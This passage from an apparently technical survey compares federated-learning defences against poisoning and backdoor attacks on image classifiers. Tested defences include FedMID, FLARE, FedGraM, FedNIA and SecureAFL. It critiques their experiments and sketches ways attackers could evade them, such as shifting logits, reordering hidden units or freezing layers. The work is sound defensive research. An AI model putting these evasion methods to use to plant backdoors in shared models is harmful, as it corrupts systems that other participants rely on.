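| FedGraM | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

RONI ("reject on negative impact") is also an output-based defence, because the server tests how each client's model affects accuracy on the server's own data and rejects the harmful ones. With 5% malicious clients, RONI was within about 2.4 points of FedGraM against all three attacks, but it fell far behind as that percentage rose. This supports the argument that class separation is more informative than accuracy when the server has little data.

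The table gives the highest accuracy each global model reached during training, so a model that climbed to 72% and then collapsed to 10% would still be listed at 72%. Accuracy at the end of training matters more in practice, because a server without a large test set couldn't tell which round had produced the best model. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging accuracy over the last ten rounds.

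The FedGraM experiments also used conditions that favour the defence. The server always removes 30% of the local models. That share was chosen from how malicious models ranked under the "A Little Is Enough" attack on CIFAR-10, and the tests include the same attack and dataset. At most 15% of clients are malicious, so the server almost never samples more attackers than it can remove.

FL-CLEANER's untargeted tests were easier in a different way. The attackers reversed the sign of their parameters, added noise to them, multiplied them by ten or set them all to 0.01. These attacks destroy an undefended model, but they are obvious. If all the parameters are 0.01, for example, every unit in a layer computes the same thing. FL-CLEANER removed every attacker and no honest clients in all of these tests. That result isn't trivial, because each of the other defences that Ben Ghali and colleagues tried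 missed some attackers in at least one test.

### How many attackers the defences can handle

In most of these tests, well under half of the clients were malicious. The maximum was 25% for FedMID and 30% for FL-CLEANER, compared with 49% for CrowdGuard.

In a test with 20 clients, Wang and colleagues found that FLARE's ASR stayed near zero as long as fewer than 30% of the clients were malicious. They describe higher shares as challenging. The voting rule itself should tolerate more attackers, as the earlier example with four among ten clients showed. FLARE therefore probably struggles because of the distances between models. With more attackers, some malicious models must be closer to honest models than other honest models are.

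Under label flipping, FedMID's accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.2% as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 25%, while the plain average's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 66.2%. These results are reassuring for systems in which attackers control only a few clients, which Chen and colleagues consider the practical case.

### Accuracy without attackers

A defence that excludes honest clients can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. With no attackers on CIFAR-10, FedMID reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for the plain average. This gap is small compared with the differences between runs. For example, FedCPA reached 70.8% without attackers but more than 74% with them, and there is no obvious reason why label-flipping attackers would improve its accuracy.

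When all clients were honest, FLARE's accuracy was below the plain average's by 0.2 points on Fashion-MNIST, 0.6 on the tissue images and 2.6 on CIFAR-10 (67.0% compared with 69.6%). A likely reason is the softmax, which can give most of the weight to a few honest clients near the centre of the group. When discussing the tests with attackers, Wang and colleagues attribute FLARE's slightly lower accuracy to the loss of useful knowledge from the malicious clients' clean data, but that can't explain a loss when there are no malicious clients.

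Hallaji and colleagues ran FedNIA with 100 honest clients, and it caught up with the plain average after its slow start. FedGraM's accuracy curve on CIFAR-10 was also similar to the plain average's, even though its server discarded 30% of the models in each round. The data was only moderately uneven in both cases, so the excluded clients' data was probably not very different from everyone else's.

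### Ranks, baselines and outside tests

Han and colleagues rank the 12 methods from best to worst for each measure on each dataset, then average the ranks. FedMID's overall average is 2.0, and Multi-Krum is next with 4.9. Ranks can combine accuracy with the ASR, but they don't reflect how large the differences are. For example, FedMID ranks first in the ASR on SVHN with 20.93%, ahead of Bucket with 20.97%.

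Half of the overall average also comes from one attack, "A Little Is Enough", which Han and colleagues ran on a single dataset. The other half comes from the simpler attacks on all four datasets. Without "A Little Is Enough", FedMID's average would be 2.3, and FedCPA would move from fourth place to second, with 3.4 instead of 5.9. FedMID would still be first, but its lead over the best parameter-based method would be much smaller.

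We can't tell from these papers which output-based defence is best, because their comparisons leave out relevant defences. Han and colleagues compared FedMID only with parameter-based defences, and so not with FLARE, which had appeared two years earlier. FedGraM's 13 competitors include neither FedMID nor FLARE. Ben Ghali and colleagues left DeepSight out of their backdoor tests because it can let some attackers through by design.

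The results for FedMID, FLARE, FedNIA, FL-CLEANER, FedGraM and FeRA all come from their designers, who have good reason to tune their own method carefully and may spend less time on the others. Results for the same method can depend on who runs the test. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, FLTrust was the only standard rule to hold up under all conditions on MNIST, but in the FedMID experiments it was less accurate under label flipping than the plain average on three of the four datasets. Different data and attacks could explain some of this, so it doesn't prove that anyone set FLTrust up badly.

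FedCPA and BaFFLe both did worse in later papers than in the papers that introduced them, although Rieger and colleagues may have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage by starting it early in training.

### Old attacks and small image models

The attacks in the FedMID and FLARE experiments were a few years old when the papers appeared. FedMID's pixel trigger follows a method from 2017, and "A Little Is Enough" is from 2019. FLARE's attacks date from 2019 and 2020. Neither paper includes the kind of optimised trigger that did best in the tests by Dao and colleagues. These triggers need smaller changes to the model, which could leave less for FedMID or FLARE to detect.

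The networks were also small. FedMID, FLARE, FedNIA, FL-CLEANER and FedGraM all defended image classifiers, and even a ResNet-18 is far smaller than a large language model with billions of parameters. These classifiers reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36% on TinyImageNet, well below what the same network can achieve with more training. Honest updates are larger and more varied early in training, so the results may not carry over to a system that fine-tunes a finished model.

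A language model would also need a different kind of test input. It takes sequences of words or word fragments, so a server can't give it an array of random numbers as FedMID does with image models. The server could instead use random text or feed noise into the first hidden layer. Hallaji and colleagues say that FedNIA could in principle work with transformers, the networks behind current language models, but their experiments don't include one.

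## Results against attackers who know the defence

Attackers can study how a published defence scores clients and design their updates to score well. The FedMID and FLARE papers each test their defence against such an attacker. Both defences mostly withstood the attacks, although neither attack was very strong. *Hammer and Anvil* uses much stronger attackers, who broke all seven defences they faced, but none of the seven compares what local models compute on test inputs.

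### What makes an adaptive test convincing

An attack that fails shows only that this particular attack doesn't work. How much a defence's success is worth therefore depends on the effort behind the attack. A convincing test meets four conditions:

- The attacker knows the scoring rule and its settings. The server may keep its test inputs secret, as one keeps a cryptographic key, but this helps little if the inputs are random noise, because attackers can draw similar noise themselves.
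- The attack optimises the score that the server calculates, or a close substitute if the score is hard to optimise directly.
- The experimenters tune the balance between scoring well and doing harm.
- They try several attacks and report the most harmful one.

A simple model shows why tuning matters. Let $b$ be the strength of a backdoor, from 0 to 1, and suppose the attacker minimises

$$(1-b)^2+10\lambda b^2$$

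The first term rewards a strong backdoor, the second penalises suspicious behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at $b=1/(1+10\lambda)$. Suppose the backdoor works if $b$ is above 0.3 and the server detects it if $b$ is above 0.4. With $\lambda=1$, $b$ is 0.09 and the backdoor doesn't work. With $\lambda=0.01$, $b$ is 0.91 and the server detects it. With $\lambda=0.2$, $b$ is 0.33, so the backdoor works and escapes detection. An experimenter who tried only the first two values would wrongly conclude that the defence is secure.

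*Hammer and Anvil* assumes an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending their own. Real attackers are unlikely to know this much, but the paper uses the argument from cryptography that a scheme that resists the strongest attacker also resists weaker ones. However, a defence that fails this test may still stop an attacker who can't see the honest updates.

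### FedMID's attacker imitates the global model

In the FedMID test, malicious clients trained on the same poisoned data as in the simple attacks, but with a penalty added to their training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}\left\|z_k^{\text{global}}-z_k^{\text{mal}}\right\|$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the poisoned data, and the penalty is the average distance between the intermediate outputs of the global and malicious models for the $M$ noise inputs. Han and colleagues reason that the global model represents all the clients, so a model that imitates it should look normal. The table shows FedMID's results as percentages.

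| Measure | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untargeted | Simple | 74.8 | 48.1 | 93.0 | 36.7 |
| | Adaptive | 70.5 | 48.2 | 93.3 | 34.4 |
| ASR, backdoor | Simple | 11.8 | 0.6 | 20.9 | 0.6 |
| | Adaptive | 13.6 | 0.7 | 21.0 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy, backdoor | Simple | 74.3 | 48.2 | 93.1 | 36.1 |
| | Adaptive | 74.0 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 33.2 |

The adaptive backdoor hardly worked. The CIFAR-10 test seems to include images of the target class. If so, an ASR of 13.6% means the model assigned about 4% of the other images to that class, up from 2%.

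The untargeted attack did more damage. Under simple label flipping, plain averaging reached 67.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.0% on TinyImageNet. FedMID's lead over those figures shrinks from 7.0 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.7 to 1.4 on TinyImageNet when the attackers know the defence. The real lead may be even smaller, because the penalty restrains the attackers, so plain averaging might also do better against them. But accuracy can differ by several points between runs, so chance may explain part of the drop.

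Han and colleagues call the loss of performance minimal compared with a baseline. In the text they name RFA as that baseline and describe it as the best one against the simple attacks, but in the table they list FedCPA. They probably meant FedCPA, since its average rank in those tests was 3.4 and RFA's was 5.4. On CIFAR-10, FedMID's ASR of 13.6% against the adaptive attack is still lower than FedCPA's 18.5% against the simple one. For untargeted attacks, FedCPA does better, with 74.9% accuracy to FedMID's 70.5%. Neither comparison shows which defence is more robust, because FedCPA wasn't tested against an attacker who knew how it worked.

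The main weakness of the test is that the penalty doesn't target FedMID's score, which compares each client's distance matrices with those of the other clients, not with the global model's. By the triangle inequality, the malicious model's matrix in a given layer differs from the global model's by at most twice the penalty for that layer. A small penalty makes the attacker resemble the global model, but honest clients have moved away from that model during training. Suppose noise inputs are on average 10 apart in one layer of the global model, and honest training raises this to between 11.8 and 12.2. An attacker that copies the global model perfectly would stay at 10 and stand out. The attacker could do better by targeting a copy of the global model trained on clean data, which it can produce without seeing anyone else's update.

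The penalty is also stricter than it needs to be, since it discourages changes that FedMID ignores, such as reordering hidden units.

Han and colleagues left out a factor to balance the two parts of the loss "for simplicity", and the distance penalty may well have been too strong. In a ResNet-18 adapted to small images, an early layer outputs 65,536 values. If each differs by 0.1, the distance is 25.6, while the classification loss for guessing among ten classes is 2.3. An attacker training on this loss would mostly learn to copy the global model. The formula also doesn't specify whether the attacker matches one layer or all of them.

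An attacker who examined the score could also make changes it doesn't detect, such as adding a constant to one class's logits, which leaves all of FedMID's distances unchanged. The small backdoor effect is encouraging, but Han and colleagues tried only one approach, so their result doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

### FLARE's attacker matches honest averages

The attacker in the FLARE test trained its model to learn the backdoor while staying accurate on clean data, keeping its update close to the average honest update, and producing penultimate-layer outputs like those of honest models. To make the outputs similar, it compared their averages for each class, using its own training images.

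Without a defence, this attack raised the global model's confidence in the attacker's label above 0.9. With FLARE, it stayed below 0.1 and the ASR was 0%. FLARE failed to detect the attacker in rounds 3 and 18, but the attack failed in those rounds too. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade FLARE and do harm at the same time.

The ASR is better evidence than the detection record. Wang and colleagues count an attacker as detected if its aggregation weight is below average, but FLARE's softmax gives most of the weight to a few clients. In the earlier example with ten clients, eight had below-average weights, and four of those were honest. Detection in 18 of 20 rounds therefore doesn't show that FLARE singled the attacker out. The two undetected rounds are far too few to show that evading detection makes an attack harmless.

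This attacker also optimised something other than the score. Its penalty compared only average outputs, while FLARE's measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), also depends on how the outputs are distributed. Suppose a unit outputs 9 and 11 for two images in an honest model, but 0 and 20 in a malicious one. Both averages are 10, so the penalty is zero, but the MMD can be large. The attacker could have used MMD as the penalty, since the formula is smooth. Lowering the MMD to honest models would bring the malicious model more of their votes.

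Wang and colleagues don't report testing other penalty strengths or other attacks. In particular, the attacker didn't try training honestly and then changing only the final layer, which FLARE doesn't examine.

### Other output-based defences

*FedGraM* compares defences against seven existing attacks, none of them designed to fool its score. An attacker who knew the score could optimise it directly by ignoring the labels and pushing the embeddings of all images apart. The server has only one image per class, so it can check whether different classes are separate but not whether images of the same class are close together. Suppose a model gives two cats and two dogs four embeddings that are all at right angles to each other. Any cat and dog the server picks will have a cosine of zero, the best possible result, even though the two cats' embeddings are no more similar than those of a cat and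 a dog.

The attacker doesn't need a perfect score, because the server discards only the worst 30% of the models. A poisoned model only has to separate the classes better than the worst honest models do, and honest clients with unusual data may produce models that separate them poorly.

Hallaji and colleagues test FedNIA against an attack they call adaptive, but the attackers don't know the defence, so the test doesn't show how FedNIA performs against attackers who do. An attacker who knew the defence would try to control at least a fifth of the sampled clients, which is more than FedNIA's threshold can exclude.

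FL-CLEANER's backdoor tests used only older attacks, which weren't designed to fool its autoencoder. An attacker doesn't have that autoencoder, but could train a similar one on its own data and use it to practise evading detection. This would work better the more closely the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors match.

One attack, Anticipate, passes FeRA's consistency filter even though it wasn't designed to. An attacker who knows the filter's three conditions needs to avoid just one of them to pass. For example, the attacker's clients could make their models less alike, but they would still have to pass FeRA's other filter, which limits how much their outputs can vary.

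### Hammer and Anvil

*Hammer and Anvil* presents a theory of backdoors based on one quantity, the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work best when $\delta$ is large, whereas fine-tuning the global model on clean data works best when $\delta$ is small. A few training steps can then remove the backdoor without ruining the model.

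An attacker can evade either kind of defence alone by choosing a suitable $\delta$. Combining them narrows the range of values that work. For example, if outlier detection stops every backdoor with $\delta$ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every one below 3, only values between 3 and 5 work. If fine-tuning could remove every backdoor with $\delta$ up to 6, no value would work. The paper conjectures that some pair of defences achieves this.

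To test the theory, the researchers designed attacks tailored to 13 defences and ran seven of them on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients. Against Krum, the attacker looked for the most harmful update that Krum would still select. Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance between models into a score and keeps the 30% of models that score best. Against this defence, the attacker trained models both to improve their own scores and to worsen those of honest clients. A similar attack on FedMID seems feasible, because FedMID's scores are also relative and mostly vary smoothly with the parameters.

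All seven defences failed. The table shows how many attackers it took to break six of them, first alone and then combined with fine-tuning. The last two columns give the combination's results against the number of attackers that broke it, or against eight attackers if it wasn't broken. Median of means averages random groups of updates, then takes the median of those averages for each parameter.

| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
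|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

The seventh defence was the fine-tuning method alone, which a single attacker broke with an ASR of 87.5%. The method trains the global model on 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than the average client has, with a learning rate that rises and falls. It also limits the size of each step, because the high learning rates often destroyed the model without that limit.

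Three of the six combinations kept the ASR below 50% against eight attackers, and they also did so on MNIST and with uneven CIFAR-10 data. That is a strong result, but with Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, more than a third of triggered images still received the attacker's label. The three combinations also had accuracies of 75% to 80%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model facing eight attackers.

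The attacks on the combinations may not have been the strongest possible. The paper argues that the best attack on the outlier detector is also the best attack on the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest $\delta$ that the detector accepts. This assumes that only $\delta$ matters. But an attacker who expects fine-tuning could look for a backdoor that survives it, even if this means a smaller $\delta$.

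### Does this apply to output-based defences?

None of the seven defences judges clients by what their models compute. MASA is the closest of the 13. Its server makes each local model unlearn the ordinary task on clean images and measures the loss, which tends to be higher for backdoored models. The researchers designed an attack on MASA but didn't run it, because they expected it to work as well as the attacks on Krum and Multi-Metrics.

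In that attack, the attacker estimates its own score using its own clean data in place of the server's. The same approach should be easier against FedMID and FedNIA, since they use random noise, which anyone can generate. But it would take experiments to show whether the attacker would find a model that both passes and does harm, because the success of such attacks on parameter-based defences doesn't show that they would work here.

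The theory doesn't carry over directly either. It implies that every outlier detector stops all backdoors above some value of $\delta$. FedMID is a counterexample if even one backdoored model gets past it. The attacker could add 1,000 to the bias of each of the ten classes in that model. All the logits would rise equally, so the predictions and FedMID's distances would stay the same, but the model's parameters would move by $1000\sqrt{10}\approx3162$. The attacker could add a million instead, so no value of $\delta$ is large enough to guarantee detection.

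The server could still combine FedMID with fine-tuning, but it would then need clean data, which FedMID's use of noise is meant to avoid.

### When evading a defence prevents harm

The claim that an attacker can't both evade FLARE and do harm holds only to the extent that the server's test inputs trigger the harmful behaviour.

Untargeted attacks are the most favourable case for the defence, because they do their harm on ordinary images. Suppose the server has 100 random images that the attacker hasn't seen, and a local model's predictions match those of an honest model on all of them. With 95% confidence, the two models disagree on at most 3% of all images of that kind, so the local model can't be much less accurate than the honest one. With ten images, the limit is 26%. FLARE's ten images all come from one class, so they don't support any such limit for the other classes.

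Comparing what local models compute checks only those models, while the server averages their parameters. An attacker could, for example, reorder a model's hidden units, which leaves its predictions unchanged but harms the averaged model. The server could detect the damage by testing the averaged model as well.

When the test inputs are noise, an attacker can do harm without its local model giving unusual outputs on them, because a model that matches honest models on noise doesn't have to match them on photos. The FedMID test fits this explanation, since the penalty made the malicious models more similar to the global model on noise, yet the untargeted attack did more damage on two of the four datasets.

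For backdoors, the conflict is weaker still, because neither noise nor clean images contain the trigger. Comparing the number of measurements with the number of parameters gives a rough idea of the attacker's freedom. In FedNIA's network for clothing images, the server measures 650 average activations, but the model has about 301,000 parameters. For small updates, keeping all 650 averages constant imposes at most 650 linear conditions, which leaves at least 300,000 independent directions in which the attacker can move the parameters without noticeably changing the averages. With 100 noise inputs, FedMID measures 4,950 distances per layer, or about 100,000 in total if it uses 20 layers, but the model has 11 million parameters.

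These figures don't show that any of the free directions leads to a working backdoor. The attacker has to find one that changes the response to the trigger, preserves accuracy on clean images and survives averaging with honest updates. Wang and colleagues' attacker didn't find one. Evading an output-based defence may therefore make attacks less successful in practice, but nothing in how these defences work prevents an update from evading them and still planting a backdoor.

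### What anyone has proved

No theorem bounds the attack success rate under FedMID or FLARE. FLARE's propositions concern the outputs on the tested images, and the FedMID paper presents only experiments.

A guarantee against backdoors would have to connect a model's behaviour on test inputs with its behaviour on triggered ones. One way is to require that the difference between two models' logits change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs. Two models that agree on a clean image would then differ by at most $K$ times the distance from that image to the triggered one. But triggers are large changes by this measure. A 5 × 5 patch in a colour image covers 75 values, and if each changes by 2, the distance is $2\sqrt{75}\approx17.3$. To guarantee that the logits stay within 1 of each other, $K$ would have to be below 0.06, which is unrealistic for an ordinary image classifier.

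Parameter-based rules have guarantees, such as the error rates for the median and the trimmed mean. These limit how far attackers can push the combined update, but they don't rule out a backdoor within that limit. *Hammer and Anvil* illustrates this with median of means, which provably limits the influence of each update. Two attackers among 20 still reached an ASR of 99.8%. They could shift each parameter only slightly, but small shifts in many parameters can together move the model much further. If each of 11 million parameters moves by 0.001, the model moves a Euclidean distance of 3.3.

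A different approach, training an ensemble of federated models, does give a guarantee that covers backdoors. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Jia and Gong that such an ensemble is secure against a limited number of malicious clients. The server trains many global models, each with a small random group of clients, and the models vote on every prediction. A malicious client can influence only the models it helps train.

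Take 100 clients, five of them malicious, and groups of five. The share of groups without a malicious client is

$$\frac{\binom{95}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}\approx0.77$$

The attackers can therefore change at most 23% of the votes. If 90% of the models would have voted "cat" for an image without the attack, at least 67% still do, whatever the attackers send. This also holds for an image with a trigger, if models trained without attackers would still recognise the cat.

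The server doesn't have to score clients, so attackers have no score to optimise. But each model learns from only five clients' data, which is likely to make it less accurate. With 500 models, each client would have to help train 25 on average. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. With 20 malicious clients, 68% of the groups would contain at least one, and the models trained by those groups could outvote the rest.

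## Uneven data, training effort and computing power

Honest clients can look like attackers if their data is unusual or their devices are slow. Han and colleagues tested FedMID with different data splits, training lengths, networks and numbers of clients. In each run, all clients made the same number of training passes and used the same network, so the results don't cover rounds that mix slow and fast devices.

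### Why honest models differ

Ben Ghali and colleagues list four ways clients' data can differ: the mix of classes, the appearance of examples within a class, the quality of the data, and the amount of data. For example, two hospitals might see the same number of tumours but use different scanners. Differences in appearance and quality are hard to simulate, so most experiments vary only the mix of classes and the amount of data.

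The FedMID experiments split each class among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution, which varies both the amount of data each client has and its mix of classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each of 20 clients gets an average of 250 images per class. Lowering the distribution's parameter, beta, from 5 to 0.25 raises the standard deviation from about 108 images to about 445. At 0.25, about half of the clients have fewer than 50 images of a given class, and one or two have more than 1,000. A client with very few pictures of birds can lose the ability to recognize them during local training, and its model's outputs then change in ways that most other clients' outputs don't.

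Differences in training effort can separate honest clients even when their data is identical. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, which it outputs for the server's test input. The global model starts at 0, and each training step closes a tenth of the gap between $w$ and the value that best fits the client's data. That value is 1 for honest clients A and B, and −1 for an attacker. Client A takes 20 steps and reaches 0.88. Client B runs on a slow phone, so it takes only one step and reaches 0.1. If the attacker also takes one step, it reaches −0.1. Client B is then 0.2 away from the attacker but 0.78 away from client A, even though A and B have the same data.

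Longer training is less of a problem if everyone trains longer. Suppose client C has unusual data and its best value is 0.5. After one step each, A and C are 0.05 apart, and A and the attacker are 0.2 apart. After 20 steps each, these distances are 0.44 and 1.76. Both grew by the same factor, so the attacker stands out as clearly as before. In real networks the distances may not grow so evenly, but the example shows why a test in which all clients train longer can't replace one in which only some do.

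### FedMID and FLARE with uneven data

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, in %) for the CIFAR-10 backdoor at different values of beta. An ASR of about 10% means the backdoor hardly works.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.9 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 54.4 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| FLTrust | 32.2 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
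| FedCPA | 32.4 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| FedMID | 22.0 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

FedMID had the lowest ASR at a beta of 0.25, but the backdoor still partly worked. At least 13% of images from outside the attacker's class received the attacker's label, up from about 2% at a beta of 0.5. FedMID's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 65.8%, which was still higher than FedCPA's 59.1%. At betas of 1 and above, the ASRs of FedMID and FedCPA were within 1.3 points. Comparing outputs therefore had a clear advantage over FedCPA's comparison of important parameters only when the data was quite uneven. Han and colleagues didn't test betas below 0.25.

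Some of the baseline figures may be wrong. At a beta of 5, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean have the same ASR and standard deviation to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The results for FedMID and FedCPA show no such duplicates in this test.

The results were similar under label flipping. At a beta of 0.25, accuracy was 66.7% with FedMID, 64.4% with the next best method and 62.3% with the plain average. At a beta of 5, accuracy was 84.3% with both FedMID and Multi-Krum, and 76.0% with the plain average.

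Wang and colleagues tested FLARE on Fashion-MNIST with a different kind of split, in which every client had the same number of images but from only some of the ten classes. FLARE's ASR was 1.6% against the backdoor attack designed for Krum and 5.0% against the one designed for the median, compared with 0% for both when the data was even. The trimmed mean was next best, with 13.3% and 75.0%. The comparison leaves out accuracy and FLTrust, which came closest to FLARE in several other tests.

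FLARE's test images all come from one class, which could cause problems with such a split. If each client had three of the ten classes, about seven in ten honest clients would have no images of the test class. Their models could partly forget the class during the five training passes, so their outputs on the test images would drift away from those of clients that have it. Training the initial model on the test images may help, but the effect could fade over many rounds.

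Han and colleagues also repeated their main tests with FedProx, which discourages clients from moving far from the global model. Each client adds a penalty to its training loss:

$$L_{\text{local}}(w)+\frac{m}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the global parameters at the start of the round and $m$ for the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's ASR was 12.0% with FedMID, 18.8% with FedCPA and 51.5% with no defence, all within a point of the results with federated averaging. Under label flipping, accuracy was 75.9% with FedMID and 69.0% with the plain average. FedMID therefore doesn't seem to depend on the details of federated averaging, but the test isn't very demanding because FedProx with a weak penalty is almost identical to federated averaging.

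### Longer training and larger networks

The next table shows the ASR (in %) for the same backdoor when all clients trained for more epochs (passes over their data) or used larger networks. The first four columns are for ResNet-18, and the last two are for the larger networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, trained for one epoch. These have about 24 and 43 million parameters, compared with 11 million for ResNet-18.

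| Method | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.9 | 38.6 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 62.0 | 51.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.4 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 20.3 |
| FLTrust | 43.4 | 43.8 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| FedCPA | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| FedMID | 11.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |

FedMID stopped the backdoor in every column, and FedCPA, a parameter-based defence, did so in all but the first. Han and colleagues had expected longer training to weaken parameter-based defences because parameters drift apart. Multi-Krum's ASR rises with the number of epochs, but only by 5 points, with standard deviations of 15 to 22 points. FedCPA's ASR falls, so any drift didn't stop it from working.

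More epochs also produced a better model, with accuracy rising from 74.3% to 88.7% under FedMID and from 69.3% to 88.2% under the plain average. If the number of rounds stayed at the default of 100, clients with ten epochs per round trained ten times as much in total as clients with one. Part of the improvement in the defences may therefore come from a better-trained global model, around which honest updates vary less. An experimenter could separate the two effects by cutting the number of rounds as the number of epochs rises.

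FLTrust had a low ASR on the larger networks, but its accuracy was only 70.1% with ResNet-50 and 58.5% with ResNet-101, while the plain average reached 83.4% and 84.6%. A model that learns the ordinary task this slowly may not have learned the backdoor either, so FLTrust's low ASR isn't a real success. FedMID combined a low ASR with accuracies of 85.9% and 84.8%. FedCPA came close, with 80.4% and 83.2%. Multi-Krum was slightly more accurate than FedMID on ResNet-101 but had a higher ASR.

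FedCPA and Multi-Krum both did better on the larger networks than on ResNet-18, so these results don't support the claim that parameter-based defences work less well as networks grow. The three networks tested are also all ResNets with batch normalisation, and a network with a different kind of normalisation would be a harder test for FedMID's noise inputs.

### More clients, with less data each

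FedMID failed most clearly with 30 clients, a fifth of them malicious, when the server sampled half of the clients in each round. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | 5 clients | 10 clients | 20 clients | 30 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, FedCPA | 10.5 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| ASR, FedMID | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 29.3 |
| Accuracy, FedCPA | 89.2 | 82.5 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| Accuracy, FedMID | 88.8 | 84.3 | 74.3 | 60.1 |

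With 30 clients, FedMID's ASR varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the 4 points by which it did worse than FedCPA could be due to chance. The rise in its ASR from 11.8% with 20 clients to 29.3% with 30 matters more, and unlucky sampling probably doesn't explain it. The server draws all four attackers in about 4% of rounds with 20 clients, and all six in less than 1% of rounds with 30. Attackers make up at most 40% of the sample in both cases.

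A more likely cause is that the clients had less data. The same 50,000 training images give each of 20 clients 2,500 on average, but each of 30 clients only about 1,700. Each client therefore takes fewer training steps per round, and the global model is less trained after 100 rounds. Honest updates at that stage may differ so much that an attacker's update no longer stands out. The test changed both the number of clients and the data per client, so it can't show which caused the failure. A test that added clients but kept 2,500 images for each would separate the two effects.

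Wang and colleagues found no such decline for FLARE. They varied the number of clients from 10 to 80 on Fashion-MNIST, with a tenth of them malicious, and the ASR stayed close to zero. That test was easier, with fewer attackers, a simpler dataset and five passes over the data per round. They plotted only the ASR, which wouldn't show any loss of accuracy from the softmax's uneven weights.

### Slow devices in the same round

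A server can give slow devices less work, for example by letting them make one pass while faster devices make ten. A defence that compares clients directly may then group slow honest clients with attackers that also trained only briefly, as client B in the example above shows.

The server could compare slow clients only with one another. But it would have to trust clients to report how much they trained, so an attacker could choose its group by lying. Smaller groups are also easier for attackers to dominate. Four attackers are a small minority among 20 clients, but they would outnumber the honest clients in a group with three slow phones.

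A slow device could also train only some of the layers and freeze the rest. If it freezes the early layers, their outputs are exactly the global model's. FedMID might rate these outputs as very abnormal or very normal. If training moves most clients' outputs in the same direction, say from 10 to 12 on some measure, the partly trained model stays at 10 and looks abnormal. If training moves some clients to 9 and others to 11, the same model is in the middle and gets an excellent score. An attacker could exploit the second case by freezing the early layers and hiding its changes in the later ones, since FedMID averages its scores over all layers.

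### Updates that arrive one at a time

Asynchronous federated learning does not wait for slow devices. The server changes the global model as soon as any client's update arrives and sends that client the new version. Slow clients therefore often train on old versions of the model. If a client starts from version 90 and the server has reached version 100 by the time the client finishes, its update is ten versions out of date.

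*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts FLARE among the defences that need a batch of updates without delay. FLARE and FedMID have nothing to compare when a single local model arrives. Waiting for a batch would solve only part of the problem, because the models in it would have started from different versions of the global model. An honest model based on version 90 might differ from one based on version 100 because it missed ten rounds of progress.

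SecureAFL is a parameter-based defence that compares each client with its own past. Let $g$ be the client's new update, $g'$ its previous one, and $w$ and $w'$ the global models on which it computed them. The server calculates

$$\lambda=\frac{\|g-g'\|}{\|w-w'\|}$$

If the update changed by 2 while the global model moved by 4, $\lambda$ is 0.5. The server accepts the update if $\lambda$ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all $\lambda$ values so far. It then uses past updates to estimate what every other client would have sent. For each parameter, it takes the median of the new update and these estimates. If it rejects the update, it uses the estimates alone.

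With this threshold, the server rejects about a fifth of honest updates even without an attack, as long as the distribution of $\lambda$ stays the same. The estimates are also rough. On Fashion-MNIST, their error was 81% of the length of the true update early in training and 59% near the end. But they still helped the defence, which had an ASR of 7% with them and 90% without them against an attack that scales up malicious updates.

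On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of 50 clients malicious, five backdoor attacks had success rates of 88% to 100% without a defence and 1% to 10% with SecureAFL. The global model misclassified 26% to 30% of clean images under these attacks, compared with 23% when all clients were honest. On Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL's results remained stable when Gao and colleagues raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50 rounds. SecureAFL also still worked when the data was very uneven, while two defences that use a small trusted dataset got much worse, probably because that dataset no longer resembled individual clients' data.

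The simulated delays are easier for a defence to handle than real ones. In each round, the server picked a random client and gave it a random recent version of the global model, so every client was sometimes fast and sometimes slow. In a real system, clients with old phones would usually be the late ones. If their owners also have different data from people with new phones, a defence could confuse slow, unusual and malicious clients with one another.

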